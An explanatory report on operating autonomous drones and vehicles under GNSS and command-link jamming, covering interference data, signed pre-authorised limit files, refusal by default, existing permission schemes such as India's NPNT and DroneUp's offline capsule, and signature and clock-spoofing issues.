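# Operating autonomous systems when navigation and communications are jammed: pre-authorised limits, safe states and reconciliation with command

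## What jamming takes away from an autonomous system

An autonomous vehicle is a drone, ship or ground vehicle that steers itself for at least part of a journey. Most depend on two kinds of radio signal. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, supply position and time. A command link, either a direct radio connection or one that runs over a mobile or satellite network, lets people supervise the vehicle, approve its next step and call it back. Denial is the loss of one or both signals, whatever the cause.

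Operators must decide in advance what an autonomous vehicle may do while nobody can reach it. One way is to load it with limits that a responsible person has signed and that its own computer can check, along with a safe state to enter when those limits no longer hold and a procedure for rejoining command once contact returns. Civil operators face this problem as well as military ones, because much of the interference that reaches civil vehicles comes from exercises, police operations and wars that do not involve them.

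### Position, time and command

A GNSS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. From four of them it can calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so position and time usually fail together. Buono, safety director at the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), lists navigation, aircraft tracking and terrain avoidance among aviation's uses of GNSS, and expects uncrewed aircraft to increase this dependence. If GNSS fails, airliners can fall back on more than 50 radio beacons that the UK maintains for the purpose, and on inertial systems, which work out movement from measured accelerations and rotations. A small drone usually has much less backup. According to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* (2026), some drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI can hold position by camera, but only between about 0.5 and 30 metres above the ground, and not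 over water or snow.

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive very weak. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a working paper of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, includes measurements by states in the Baltic region. The interfering signals measured −120 to −80 dBm, compared with −160 to −130 dBm for the satellite signals. An increase of 10 on this scale means ten times the power, so the weakest interference was ten times as strong as the strongest satellite signal, and the strongest interference was at least 100,000 times as strong.

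A command signal usually comes from closer to the vehicle than a GNSS signal and arrives stronger, but many small drones receive it in licence-exempt bands shared with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Other operators control their drones over mobile networks, which take part of their timing from GNSS. Finland requires its networks to withstand at least two weeks of GNSS disruption, and Traficom, the national communications agency, has seen no effect on them so far. But its *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) describes separate interference on mobile frequencies near the south-eastern border, where calls drop or fail to connect.

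### Jamming, spoofing and accidental loss

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines jamming as a transmission that does not mimic GNSS but prevents a receiver from acquiring and tracking it (quoted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, 2026). It defines spoofing as a transmission of GNSS-like signals that the receiver may accept in place of the real ones, which can produce a false position, date or time. The effects of spoofing may begin at once or after a delay, and they can outlast the transmission.

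When a jammed receiver stops producing a position, the crew or the software can react to the gap, but a spoofed receiver may keep producing positions that look normal. For this reason, *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk. Spoofing can also spread a false time. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt (2026) quotes an airline pilot who says crews sometimes have to disconnect their clocks from GPS by hand.

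Signals can also be lost by accident. IATA lists solar storms, reflections from buildings and faulty television transmitters; DroneXL adds mobile phone masts, badly shielded video transmitters and obstruction by terrain. Whether the cause is deliberate or accidental matters a good deal to investigators and affects how long the outage is likely to last. It matters less to the vehicle's response in the first minute, because the same functions stop working either way. Rules for denial can therefore start from what the vehicle has lost. Spoofing is the exception, because it gives no outward sign and the vehicle has to detect it by comparing GNSS with its other sensors.

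### How common interference is

The CAA's *Upcoming Jamming Activity Jul/Aug 2026* (2026), a new short alert on its website, gives notice of "a significant number" of jamming activities over the two months. It warns that most such events affect both GNSS and the licence-exempt frequencies that drones use, and refers readers to circular P 046/2023. In July 2026, sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reported that the CAA had issued sweeping guidance after a "dramatic increase" in jamming by military and law enforcement agencies, but the document attached to the article is the same circular, so the guidance itself appears to be three years old.

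Large military trials have disturbed GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles (185 km) away, according to CAA guidance reported by sUAS News. Operators usually get a few days' notice of these trials and can choose not to fly. They may get no notice when police set up a jammer in response to a sudden threat. Lower-power jammers are now regularly used to protect public events.

The figures are much higher around the Baltic. In six blocks of airspace from Poland to Finland, the share of flights that met interference rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and it passed 42% in some blocks. The monthly counts in ICAO's paper add up to 122,607 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, and the paper traces the interference to Russian territory. Traficom recorded a further clear rise from February 2026, though it cautions that better monitoring explains part of the longer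 trend.

IATA's data, which come from airlines that share their flight recordings, cover far more of the world. GPS losses per 1,000 flights doubled from 28.1 in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then rose only slightly, to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Interference seems to have levelled off at a high rate worldwide while still worsening in particular regions. Hunt cites an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day in spring 2026. At sea, the maritime intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected vessels in the Persian Gulf at the start of the Iran war, according to The Business Times' *Vast ship clusters, speeding tankers point to Strait of Hormuz jamming* (2026). EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future despite diplomatic efforts to stop it.

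None of these numbers transfers directly to drones. Interference travels in straight lines, so an airliner at 10 km receives transmissions that the curve of the Earth blocks from a drone at 100 metres. An Estonian air traffic controller gives this as the reason Tallinn Airport has not been disrupted, in ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*. The same article reports effects on drones near Estonia's eastern border, where the police have set up a 5 km no-fly zone. A low-flying drone is probably less exposed than an airliner to a distant military transmitter, but more exposed to a small jammer in a passing car. Which effect matters more is an open question, and the CAA is still collecting reports from drone operators through its *Operator Survey*.

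### The four losses

In a hypothetical example, a drone carries medical supplies from a depot to a hospital 30 km away and then flies back. It travels at 20 metres per second, so each leg takes 25 minutes, and it has permission to fly within a corridor extending 500 metres to either side of its route.

Jamming first deprives the drone of a position it can trust. The drone can still hold a heading, but it cannot correct for wind it cannot measure, and a steady crosswind of 5 metres per second would carry it from the centre of the corridor to the edge in 100 seconds. Inertial sensors help only briefly on small aircraft. DroneXL cites the documentation of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, which says that flight on inertial data alone can realistically last at most 10 to 30 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the drone would cover 200 to 600 metres of a 30 km route in that time.

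Losing a trusted time source matters less on a flight this short, at least under jamming, because an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only 0.03 seconds in 25 minutes. Spoofing is more serious because a drone that accepts a false date could treat an expired permission as current. On a voyage of weeks, or after a restart that clears the clock, jamming alone may make the clock's time unreliable.

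When jamming cuts the command link, the drone can no longer get human approval. If the hospital's landing site is occupied, for example, nobody can consent to its using another. The operator also can't recall the drone if, say, a rescue helicopter needs the corridor. A designer can make the loss of approval fairly safe by having the drone wait or take a default course. The loss of recall is harder to handle because the drone can't tell whether the operator is content with the flight or trying to stop it.

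Each signal is also the usual backup for the other. On 9 November 2026, interference over the Netherlands and its neighbours disturbed the navigation of about 80 aircraft, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026), or about 50 by another count. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the seven approaching Amsterdam kept radio contact with air traffic control and landed safely. A drone with a command link but no GNSS can get similar help from an operator who steers it by camera. A drone with GNSS but no link can accurately fly a planned route or return to its starting point. If both signals are jammed, neither remedy works. DJI's documentation warns that an aircraft told to return home on degraded GPS may instead land where it is, and an operator without a link would not learn where that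 was.

Even getting the jamming stopped depends on communication. For trials in 2024, the CAA's *Notification of Jamming Trial RAF Spadeadam* (2024) listed a telephone number and a radio frequency on which pilots could ask for an emergency halt. AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in King Air Crash* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026 controllers in New Mexico asked the US military to halt GPS jamming during the flight of an air ambulance that then crashed, killing all four people on board. Investigators had not determined a probable cause. A drone's operator could make the same request, but would first have to guess that jamming had caused the loss of contact.

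In its alert, the CAA describes losing both navigation and communications as the usual effect of a jamming event, so it would be a mistake to treat this double loss as a rare coincidence of two separate failures. Greater autonomy does not remove the problem. *Navigating Without GPS*, a Belfer Center paper on American military systems, argues that as vehicles become more autonomous, they depend less on the communications link and more on their own navigation.

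### Three simple policies and a fourth

The simplest instruction is to stop at once, which suits a ground vehicle on a quiet site. A drone that has lost its position cannot hover over one spot, so the delivery drone would have to come down on whatever is below, which may be a motorway or a lake. ArduPilot lands by default when its position estimate fails. Stopping at once also lets anyone with a transmitter end a flight where they choose, and in a war an enemy could halt a whole fleet by switching on a jammer.

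Carrying on with the last order avoids that, and is probably the best choice available if only the link has gone and nothing on the route has changed. The November interference over the Netherlands lasted 19 minutes by one reconstruction. In that time the drone could cover about 23 km of its 30 km leg, so a delivery that continued would have been nearly complete when the signals came back. However, receivers can take longer to recover than the interference lasts. IATA found that airliners' receivers often needed more than 30 minutes, which is longer than the drone needs to fly the whole leg. Because the order has no expiry, the drone will keep going even if its landing site has closed or a helicopter has entered its corridor. Without GNSS the drone may not be able to carry out the order at all, and under spoofing it may follow the route in false coordinates while it flies somewhere else.

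The remaining simple policy is to let the onboard software decide. Good software can choose an empty field rather than a road and handle situations that no planner foresaw. But it lacks information that would have arrived over the link, such as an airspace closure, and interference can corrupt the information it does have. DroneXL notes that on PX4, another open-source autopilot, a false position can make the aircraft respond as if it had crossed a geofence (a virtual boundary). Better software would make fewer such errors, but it would still be acting without the agreement of anyone responsible for the flight. This objection is strongest when the vehicle carries a weapon.

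Limits authorised in advance combine parts of each of these policies. The limits are signed and machine-checkable. Together they are called an envelope, and the person or body that authorises them is the issuer. The medical drone's envelope might let it continue towards the hospital without contact until a stated time, as long as it can show that it is still inside the corridor, and let it land only at listed sites. The software may choose among the actions the envelope allows. If a condition fails, the drone goes to a safe state that the issuer has already accepted for that part of the route, and it keeps a record for the operator to examine later.

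This approach combines existing practices. Aviation already has lost-link procedures and digital flight permissions, and engineers build tamper-resistant logs and monitors that override faulty software. No single standard defines the whole combination, and "signed local envelope" is not a settled term for it.

An envelope moves human approval to before departure and replaces recall with an expiry time, so an operator who cannot stop the drone at least knows when its permission runs out. It does not restore either signal. The drone still has to estimate its position and the time from its own sensors and clock, and a corridor limit protects people on the ground only as far as those estimates are accurate. The envelope also shifts work onto the issuer, who has to judge before any jamming starts which actions will still be acceptable 20 minutes into a flight that nobody can see.

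## Writing the limits in advance

An envelope is a short data file that the vehicle's computer reads before departure and checks throughout the trip. A limit is worth including only if the vehicle can measure the relevant quantity and act on the result. Most drones cannot do this for "keep away from crowds", but they can for "stay inside this polygon" as long as their position estimate is sound. Much of the work of writing an envelope is turning sensible but vague instructions into ones a small computer can check.

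### What the file has to contain

The file starts by identifying the issuer, so that the vehicle can confirm that the signature belongs to someone entitled to grant the permission and an investigator can later find out who accepted the risk. It then identifies the vehicle, normally one airframe by serial number, because limits that suit one aircraft may be unsafe for a heavier one. A careful issuer adds the software version and maximum load for the same reason.

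The next limits are area, height and time. The area is a polygon or a corridor. The height limits need a stated reference, because in hilly country height above the take-off point and height above the ground can differ by hundreds of metres. The time limit sets when the authorisation starts and ends.

The permitted acts form a closed list, such as taking off, following the corridor, hovering and landing at a listed site. Even if the drone refuses everything outside this list, a list of forbidden acts helps catch drafting errors. For example, an issuer who permits the drone to leave its centreline to avoid obstacles may not have noticed that this lets it pass over a school.

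Numerical budgets limit running totals, such as energy used, distance flown, minutes without contact and landing attempts. They are needed because a vehicle can stay within its other limits at every moment and still end up in danger. For example, a drone can drain its battery by circling without leaving its corridor.

The minimum navigation quality is the largest position uncertainty at which the vehicle may continue. Without this limit, a drone whose position estimate is 600 metres wrong could calculate that it is on the centreline and continue. A numerical limit is better than a requirement for a particular sensor. A rule that GNSS must be working would stop a jammed drone that could still find its position by camera, but would let a drone with a spoofed receiver continue.

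The envelope lists fallback sites in order of preference. The issuer has to choose them before departure because their suitability depends on facts the drone can't sense, such as whether a farmer has agreed to let it use a field. The envelope also specifies which records the drone must keep and how often it must write them.

Last, the file has to cover expiry. An aircraft can still be in the air when its permission expires, so the envelope has to end the permission to carry out the task without ending the permission to land.

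### Refusal by default

An autonomous system should refuse any act that its envelope does not expressly permit, mainly because a missing prohibition can do more harm than a missing permission. If the issuer forgets to permit something useful, the flight may fail, but forgetting to prohibit something dangerous may get someone hurt, and nobody can send the missing prohibition while communications are jammed. The issuer can list a dozen acceptable acts for a given flight but cannot list every unacceptable one, especially when the software plans its own manoeuvres.

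*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) builds the same default into a formal model of what software agents may do. The person in charge sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below that ceiling, authority shrinks when the evidence supporting it no longer applies and can recover when the evidence returns. The paper's example is a trading program tested under normal market conditions. In a severe market disruption, it might have to take smaller positions, obtain human approval for each trade, or only make recommendations. A jammed drone can do something like taking smaller positions by flying more slowly or staying closer to its centreline, but it can't ask for human approval.

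Shajari tested the model only on simulated trading, where refusal is simpler. A rejected order leaves the account as it was, whereas a drone that rejects a turn is still moving at 20 metres per second. Refusal by default is safe on a vehicle only if the vehicle can always physically carry out at least one permitted act. Suppose an envelope permits landing only at listed fields, and a headwind leaves the drone without enough charge to reach any of them. Every possible act then breaks a rule, and the drone's behaviour depends on how a programmer handled the error. Before signing, the issuer can look for such gaps by having a computer step through the corridor and test, at each point and for each combination of lost signals, whether a permitted act remains.

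Shajari also warns that a policy requirement protects no one if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it. A rule against frightening livestock, for instance, would make an envelope look more careful without changing what the drone does.

### Rules that require a human answer

Operating manuals contain many instructions to ask someone, and machine-readable rules can too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture for AI agents of all kinds, in which a program checks each proposed act against rules that a responsible person has approved. One possible verdict is "escalate", which holds the act until a named person decides on it. Blycha and colleagues recognise that escalation can fail, but the failures they discuss come from tired or inattentive reviewers. They suggest adding a second approver, or narrowing the agent's scope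 when too many requests arrive. Neither measure helps when jamming prevents a drone from sending the request.

Without a link, an unanswered request has to count as a refusal. If silence counted as consent, anyone with a jammer could authorise the requested act. A jammer can still block the act, but the issuer can plan for that by choosing what the drone does instead. A complete rule therefore includes the request, a deadline and what the drone does if no answer arrives in time. The deadline should be short, and zero if the drone has also lost its position. In the 5-metre-per-second crosswind of the earlier example, a drone that waited 60 seconds for an answer without knowing its position could drift 300 metres.

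The issuer also has to word each question so that "no" is the safe answer. "Ask before landing anywhere that is not on the list" meets this requirement because a refusal leaves the listed sites available. If the rule were "Ask before making an emergency landing", a refusal would keep a failing aircraft in the air.

Product descriptions sometimes overlook the difficulty of writing limits in advance. The Technology Innovation Institute's *The Zero Trust Autonomous Systems Platform (ZTASP)* describes a system from Abu Dhabi that enforces policy on each vehicle and is meant for places where communications have failed. It also says that all actions are "reviewed and authorised". Both statements can be true of a vehicle cut off from its operators only if the review took place before departure. The quality of the written limits then matters more than the human oversight that the description emphasises.

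### Three existing designs

India came closest to putting signed permissions into general use. Its No Permission, No Takeoff (NPNT) scheme required a module on the drone to keep the motors off unless it held a valid permission file signed by the government's online platform. *NPNT Test Tool*, a 2021 manual from the Quality Council of India, sets out the file format and the tests for certifying a drone.

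The file contains identifiers for the operator and the drone, the number of permitted take-offs, the maximum total weight, the maximum height, start and end times, and the corners of the permitted area. The manual's sample covers a plot of roughly 140 by 95 metres, up to 200 feet (61 metres), for eight hours and ten take-offs. Testers load both correct files and files with deliberate faults. The drone must start when given a correct file, and must refuse to start if the signature is invalid, if the drone's identifier, its registration number or the operator's identifier is wrong, or if the current time or place is outside the limits.

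In the flight tests, a tester flies the drone out of its permitted area and back, and on another flight keeps it in the air past the end time. To pass, the drone has to record each breach at least once a second in a signed log, but it doesn't have to turn back or land. In one sample log it stays outside the boundary for about 15 seconds, and in another it lands 64 seconds after the first entry for flying beyond the time limit. QCI therefore tested whether the drone locks before take-off and records breaches afterwards. That is reasonable when a pilot is flying the drone and can answer for the breach, but a drone that has lost its link needs the limit itself to trigger an action.

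NPNT's legal status changed quickly. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Drone Ecosystem Policy Roadmap*, from January 2019, proposed keeping it in the next version of the rules. The rules of March 2021 then applied it to every drone except those under 250 grams, according to Mondaq's *The Unmanned Aircraft System Rules 2021 Key Highlights and Summary*. Companies and researchers objected to the paperwork, and the government replaced those rules within months. Its announcement, carried in DeshGujarat's *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021* (2021), listed NPNT among features that it would require later, with six months' notice. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review found no mandatory safety features in force at that point, though they expected some soon.

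Later accounts conflict on whether NPNT remained mandatory. Mondaq's *Drone Regulatory Developments In India* still lists it as mandatory under the August 2021 rules, but the bill that the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) drafted to replace those rules again leaves the required features to later government notices. NDTV's *Drones Are Everywhere Now*, a 2026 guide for the public, says a registered drone may fly up to 400 feet in uncontrolled "green" zones without permission, while flights near airports need approval through the online platform. The online approval probably survived for controlled airspace, and the lock on the aircraft probably never became a general requirement again. The history suggests that the burden of obtaining permissions held the scheme back more than any technical fault in the files.

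The American drone company DroneUp has drafted a file for flights that begin after the internet connection is lost. In *Disconnected and Austere Operations*, Lamprecht calls it an offline capsule and describes four authorisation profiles. A per-flight authorisation covers one flight plan with a tight time window. A time-bounded authorisation covers an area and a height band for hours or days, for example during a wildfire. A future-dated authorisation lets a pilot obtain permission before travelling to a site without coverage. A blanket authorisation lets a qualified operator repeat one type of work, such as inspecting power lines, over a broad area for a long period. All four use the same file format, but the longer-lasting ones come with stricter audits.

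The company's servers always issue the capsule online, after checking the pilot's credentials and looking for conflicts with other air traffic. For a future-dated or blanket authorisation, that traffic check may be days or months old when the drone takes off.

A capsule takes up about 2.3 to 5.8 kilobytes, with a target of 4 or less. Certificates that prove the aircraft's identity take up about 1.5 kilobytes. The route or area, with its heights and times, takes between 200 bytes and 2 kilobytes, and encrypted details of the pilot and operator take up to 2 kilobytes more. Much of the capsule is devoted to identity because it is also meant for police officers and inspectors who want to check a drone overhead without an internet connection. As in India, the aircraft will not fly if the signature, the time window or the match to the airframe fails.

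Lamprecht's list of fields includes no fallback sites, budgets, minimum navigation quality or action at expiry. The capsule shows whether a flight has permission, and other software handles the drone's response to trouble. Lack of space can't explain the omission, because a landing site's two coordinates, height and radius fit in about 12 bytes, so 20 sites would add roughly 240 bytes. An operator could add the missing fields to the same signed file, and probably should, because the issuer can't be said to have accepted a fallback site that anyone can edit after signing.

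Blycha and colleagues, writing in November 2026, deal more directly with a vehicle that is already out of contact. In their military version, a planner writes a mission plan in the usual format for orders and pairs paragraphs with machine-checkable rules. Each rule contains a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice required. When an officer approves the plan, the rules take effect and the system records that officer as the person who set the limits. Officers can therefore approve text they can read, but somebody still has to confirm that each rule means the same as its paragraph.

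The paper illustrates this with a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where the link is likely to drop. A dedicated chip in the drone checks every manoeuvre against four rules before the drone carries it out. The command system's computers apply two more rules after the drone reconnects and returns its records. While out of contact, the drone has authority to act only within the plan's limits on area and time. For weapons, the paper adds limits on the type of target.

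Dividing the rules this way forces the planner to work out which ones the drone can evaluate alone. If a rule requires outside information, such as the position of other aircraft, the planner must either leave it to the later check or replace it with a stricter rule that the drone can evaluate on board. Because a later check cannot prevent harm, it is far better suited to matters like accounting for flying hours than to choosing a landing site.

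Only the Indian design has had legal force and a certification process, and QCI's manual does not give the number of flights made under it. DroneUp's document is still a draft and lists the file format among the decisions blocking further work. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture is a proposal with a provisional patent application for its enforcement chip, and empirical validation is among its open questions. None of the three sets of documents reports a flight through actual jamming.

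### The delivery drone's envelope

The following envelope covers the medical drone's outbound flight. The figures are illustrative, and a real operator would derive them from the aircraft's performance and a survey of the route.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The operator's duty flight manager, acting within the aviation authority's approval for the route |
| Vehicle | One airframe, by serial number, with the approved software version and a sealed box of up to 2 kg |
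| Task | One flight from the depot to the hospital |
| Area | 500 m either side of the 30 km centreline |
| Height | 60 to 120 m above ground; lower only when taking off or landing |
| Validity window | Take-off from 10:00 to 10:05; permission to deliver ends at 10:35 |
| Permitted acts | Take off; follow the corridor; leave the centreline to avoid an obstacle; hover for up to 60 seconds; land at the hospital; divert to a fallback site and land |
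| Forbidden acts | Fly within 150 m of the school at kilometre 12; land on an occupied site; release the box in flight; accept a new destination without the issuer's signature |
| Numerical budgets | 35 km flown before any diversion; 20 minutes without contact; two landing attempts per site; a diversion must begin while enough charge remains to reach a fallback site with 20% left |
| Minimum navigation quality | En route, position uncertainty of no more than 150 m at 99% probability, with the whole circle of uncertainty inside the corridor; for landing, 3 m or a clear camera view of the site's painted marker |
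| Fallback sites, in order | The hospital, if within 5 km and unoccupied; the nearest usable one of five surveyed fields, at kilometres 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25; the depot, if within 5 km; a slow descent on the spot, steering by camera away from people and roads |
| Records | Time, position, uncertainty and remaining budgets once a second; every refusal, with the rule that caused it |
| At expiry, or if any limit fails | Stop the delivery, go to the first available fallback site, land, switch off the motors and keep the box locked; permission to land does not expire |

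The return flight needs its own envelope. Hospital staff can load one by cable while the drone is on the ground, so using a single file for both legs would save little work and leave the return flight relying on information nearly an hour old.

The hospital is both the destination and the first fallback because, if the window closes when the drone is 2 km away, flying on to a prepared pad with staff present is safer than turning back to an empty field. Descending on the spot is the last fallback, so the drone always has an option left. It is also the only action that may override the exclusion around the school, because a drone that can't determine its position can't check whether it is inside the excluded area.

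Most of the entries replace a judgement with something measurable. Where a pilot would judge whether the hospital's pad is safe to use, the envelope requires only a camera check that nothing is standing on it. That check would miss loose sheeting that the drone's downdraught could blow into someone's face, and it might reject a safe pad because of a shadow.

### Stale judgements and the price of narrow limits

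The main objection to envelopes is that the person who signs one doesn't know what will have changed by the time the drone relies on it. A building or a power line may stay the same for years and a weather forecast may hold for a few hours, but a landing pad can become occupied within two minutes. A second difficulty is that some standards are hard to write as rules at all. Laws and manuals use phrases such as "take reasonable care" to cover circumstances that nobody has thought of.

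Blycha and colleagues accept much of this. They compare their rules to an investor's standing instructions to buy and sell shares at set prices. The investor remains responsible for the trades even though the decision came earlier. But they concede that a rule does not constrain anything its author left out, and they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing an objective will often push an omitted quantity to an extreme. For example, a drone that minimises energy use might fly the whole route at the lowest permitted height if that saves power, even though the issuer never meant to expose every village along the route to noise.

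The usual reply is that the issuer can narrow the limits until the remaining risk is acceptable. This works well against staleness if each permission expires by the time the facts behind it go out of date. If a fact changes too quickly for any practical time limit, the issuer can require a fresh check on board, as the envelope does for the pad. For vague standards, Blycha and colleagues describe a useful rule under which a learned component can tighten an agent's authority but never widen it. The drone's image-recognition software could then reject a field that looks wrong, but it could not approve a field that isn't on the list, however high its confidence.

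Narrowing the limits has drawbacks, though, and some are easy to calculate for the delivery drone. If its speed of 20 metres per second is airspeed, a headwind lengthens the trip. Leaving at 10:00 gives it 35 minutes to reach the hospital, enough to arrive against an average headwind of up to 5.7 metres per second. A 30-minute window reduces that to 3.3 metres per second. A 26-minute window reduces it to 0.8, so the operator would have to cancel on all but the calmest days. Halving the corridor's width would also halve the time a drone without a position fix could drift before reaching the edge, from 100 seconds to 50 in the earlier crosswind.

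The limit on time without contact is harder to choose. With the 20 minutes in the table, the drone could have flown through the 19-minute interference over the Netherlands in November 2026 if it had another way to fix its position. With a limit of 5 minutes, it would have flown 6 km and then diverted to a field. The shorter limit gets the drone out of the way sooner if a rescue helicopter needs the corridor.

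Suppose that the operator makes ten flights a day, that one flight in 50 loses contact for between 5 and 20 minutes, and that a helicopter needs the corridor during one flight in 2,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the decision depends on. If the two events are independent, they coincide on one flight in 100,000, or about once in 27 years. In that time, about 2,000 deliveries would land in fields under the 5-minute budget. Each of those landings carries some risk and leaves a patient waiting while someone drives out to collect the box. On these assumptions, the longer budget is clearly better.

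The events may well not be independent, because the threat that leads police to set up a jammer could also bring a helicopter. If one loss of contact in 100 came with a helicopter in the corridor, the coincidence would occur about once every 16 months, and the 5-minute budget would look much more sensible. The right figure depends on why contact tends to fail along that route, so an issuer can't simply choose the stricter number as a precaution.

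Tightening the limits an issuer has thought of also does little to make up for the ones the issuer forgot. A lower speed limit does little to protect against an unmapped crane. Shorter windows and smaller areas help somewhat more, because they reduce exposure to every hazard, including unforeseen ones. Even so, the reply is convincing only where the vehicle can stop without much harm. It is much weaker for a ship in a crowded strait, where stopping creates a hazard, or for a delivery of blood to a patient who will die without it.

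Excessive caution also does little harm to the issuer. A flight manager who sets a 5-minute budget is unlikely to be blamed for a late box but could be blamed heavily for a collision, so the limits protect the manager while the hospital and its patients bear the delays. Blycha and colleagues raise a similar problem in commercial contracts, where an organisation may end up in breach if the learned component wrongly narrows its agent's authority. They would have both parties agree how far the component can narrow it. For the delivery drone, that would give the hospital a say in the contact budget before the flight manager signs.

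## Signing the envelope and making it expire

Once the flight manager has settled the limits, the drone must be able to detect whether the approved file has been altered and whether the approval has expired. A digital signature almost completely solves the problem of detecting alterations. Expiry is harder to check because it depends on a clock that an attacker may be able to change.

### From limits to signature

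A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, a short string of bytes, from a file's contents. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible, so a drone can carry the public key without letting a thief sign files.

Before signing the envelope, the issuer's software converts it into one fixed sequence of bytes. Otherwise, a computer could write the same limits in many ways, with the fields in a different order or a height as 120 or 120.0, and a signature on one version would not match another. It is more dangerous if one file can be read in two ways. If a file gives the height limit as both 120 and 1,200 metres, the program that checks it might read the first value and the autopilot the second. A fixed encoding allows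 only one way to write each envelope, and the drone rejects anything else. For DroneUp's capsule, Lamprecht is still weighing a compact binary format against a text format with better tools.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, set out the next steps for robots that take instructions from language models. The software puts a fixed label in front of the encoded mission and computes a hash of the two together. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the input changes. The issuer then signs the hash:

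signature = Sign(private key, Hash(label + encoded envelope))

The label marks the data as a mission, so an attacker can't pass off a signature made for something else, such as a log entry, as an approval. A version number inside the encoding prevents the meaning of the fields from changing unnoticed. The robot keeps the operator's plain-language request for use in explanations but acts only on the encoded version.

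Signatures now take up little space. DroneUp allows 96 bytes for its capsule's signature. They may grow as designers prepare for quantum computers, which could break today's common signature methods. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, an American standard meant to resist quantum attacks, is 2,420 bytes, or about 60% of the capsule's 4-kilobyte target. The certificates inside the capsule would need larger signatures too.

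### Loading and checking

The drone must also check that the public key belongs to the issuer. DroneUp's design uses a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular holder. The chain starts with a root key, whose private half stays in an offline hardware device. Staff bring it online only on rare, audited occasions to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which in turn sign certificates for the keys in everyday use. Every aircraft leaves the factory with the root public key fixed in its secure element, so it can trace a signature back to the root without contacting anyone.

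Staff can load the file through a pilot's phone, a mobile network, a local ground station or a cable. The route doesn't have to be secure, because an altered file will fail the check, although someone who controls the route could still withhold a newer file. The drone then works through five checks:

1. Do the certificates lead from the issuer's key back to the root?
2. Does the signature match the file?
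3. Is the serial number in the file this vehicle's own?
4. Is the current time inside the validity window?
5. Is the file's one-time number unused?

If any answer is no, the drone stays on the ground.

The serial number prevents an operator from using one approval for a whole fleet, and the one-time number prevents reuse of an approval meant for a single flight. The one-time number adds little to the medical drone's envelope, which allows take-off only between 10:00 and 10:05, but it matters much more for a blanket authorisation that lasts for months. In Lamprecht's draft, police devices and the company's servers check for reused numbers. This can reveal a second flight but can't prevent it, so the aircraft should run the check itself.

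A replaced envelope causes a similar problem. If the flight manager signs a file at 09:30 and a corrected one at 09:50 that avoids a new crane, both signatures remain valid. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for permissions that work offline, warns that an attacker can reuse old tokens unless a revocation has arrived or the tokens have expired. Numbering the envelopes in order helps, because the secure element can store the highest number it has accepted in a counter that only goes up, and reject anything lower. This takes almost no memory, but staff have to load envelopes in sequence.

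### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the issuer's private key signed the envelope and that its bytes haven't changed since. It can't show that the person at the keyboard was the flight manager, or that the limits are sensible. If a typing error puts the hospital's landing pad in the car park, the file will still pass every check. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that even when forging a signature is practically impossible, a robot can still fail because its software picked the wrong object or confused two rooms.

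The signature also doesn't make the drone's position estimate true. Blycha and colleagues argue that technical authorisation doesn't settle whether the authority behind it was validly granted or who is legally responsible. For example, a manager whom the operator suspended yesterday may still have a working key. Requiring two people to sign risky missions guards against one stolen key or one rogue employee, but protects less well against a mistake that both overlook.

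### Clocks that an attacker can change

An attacker who turns a drone's clock back can revive an expired permission, and one who turns it forward can cancel a valid one. *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025), by the British security firm Pen Test Partners, reports that many GPS receivers reject backward jumps in time but accept forward ones, so a false future date can remain after the spoofing stops. In The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024), the firm's founder describes an airliner whose clocks jumped ahead by years. It lost its encrypted communications, and engineers spent weeks resetting it. The firm's own article describes what may be the same aircraft, out of service for two weeks. It says the certificates on board failed because they were not yet valid, although a clock running ahead should make them appear expired.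 A large enough error in either direction will invalidate a certificate.

One defence is a signed time anchor, a message giving the time, signed by a trusted server. A signature alone is not enough, because an attacker can record the message and deliver it an hour late. To prevent this, a device using the internet protocol Roughtime sends the server a random number, which the server works into its signed reply along with the time and a margin of error (Ladd and Dansarie, *Roughtime*, 2026). The reply therefore can't be older than the request. If it takes two seconds to arrive, the device knows the time to within about two seconds plus the margin. Internet standards officials approved the protocol in March 2026, but only as an experimental one (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026). Roughtime needs a connection, so a drone can collect an anchor at the depot but not while its link is jammed.

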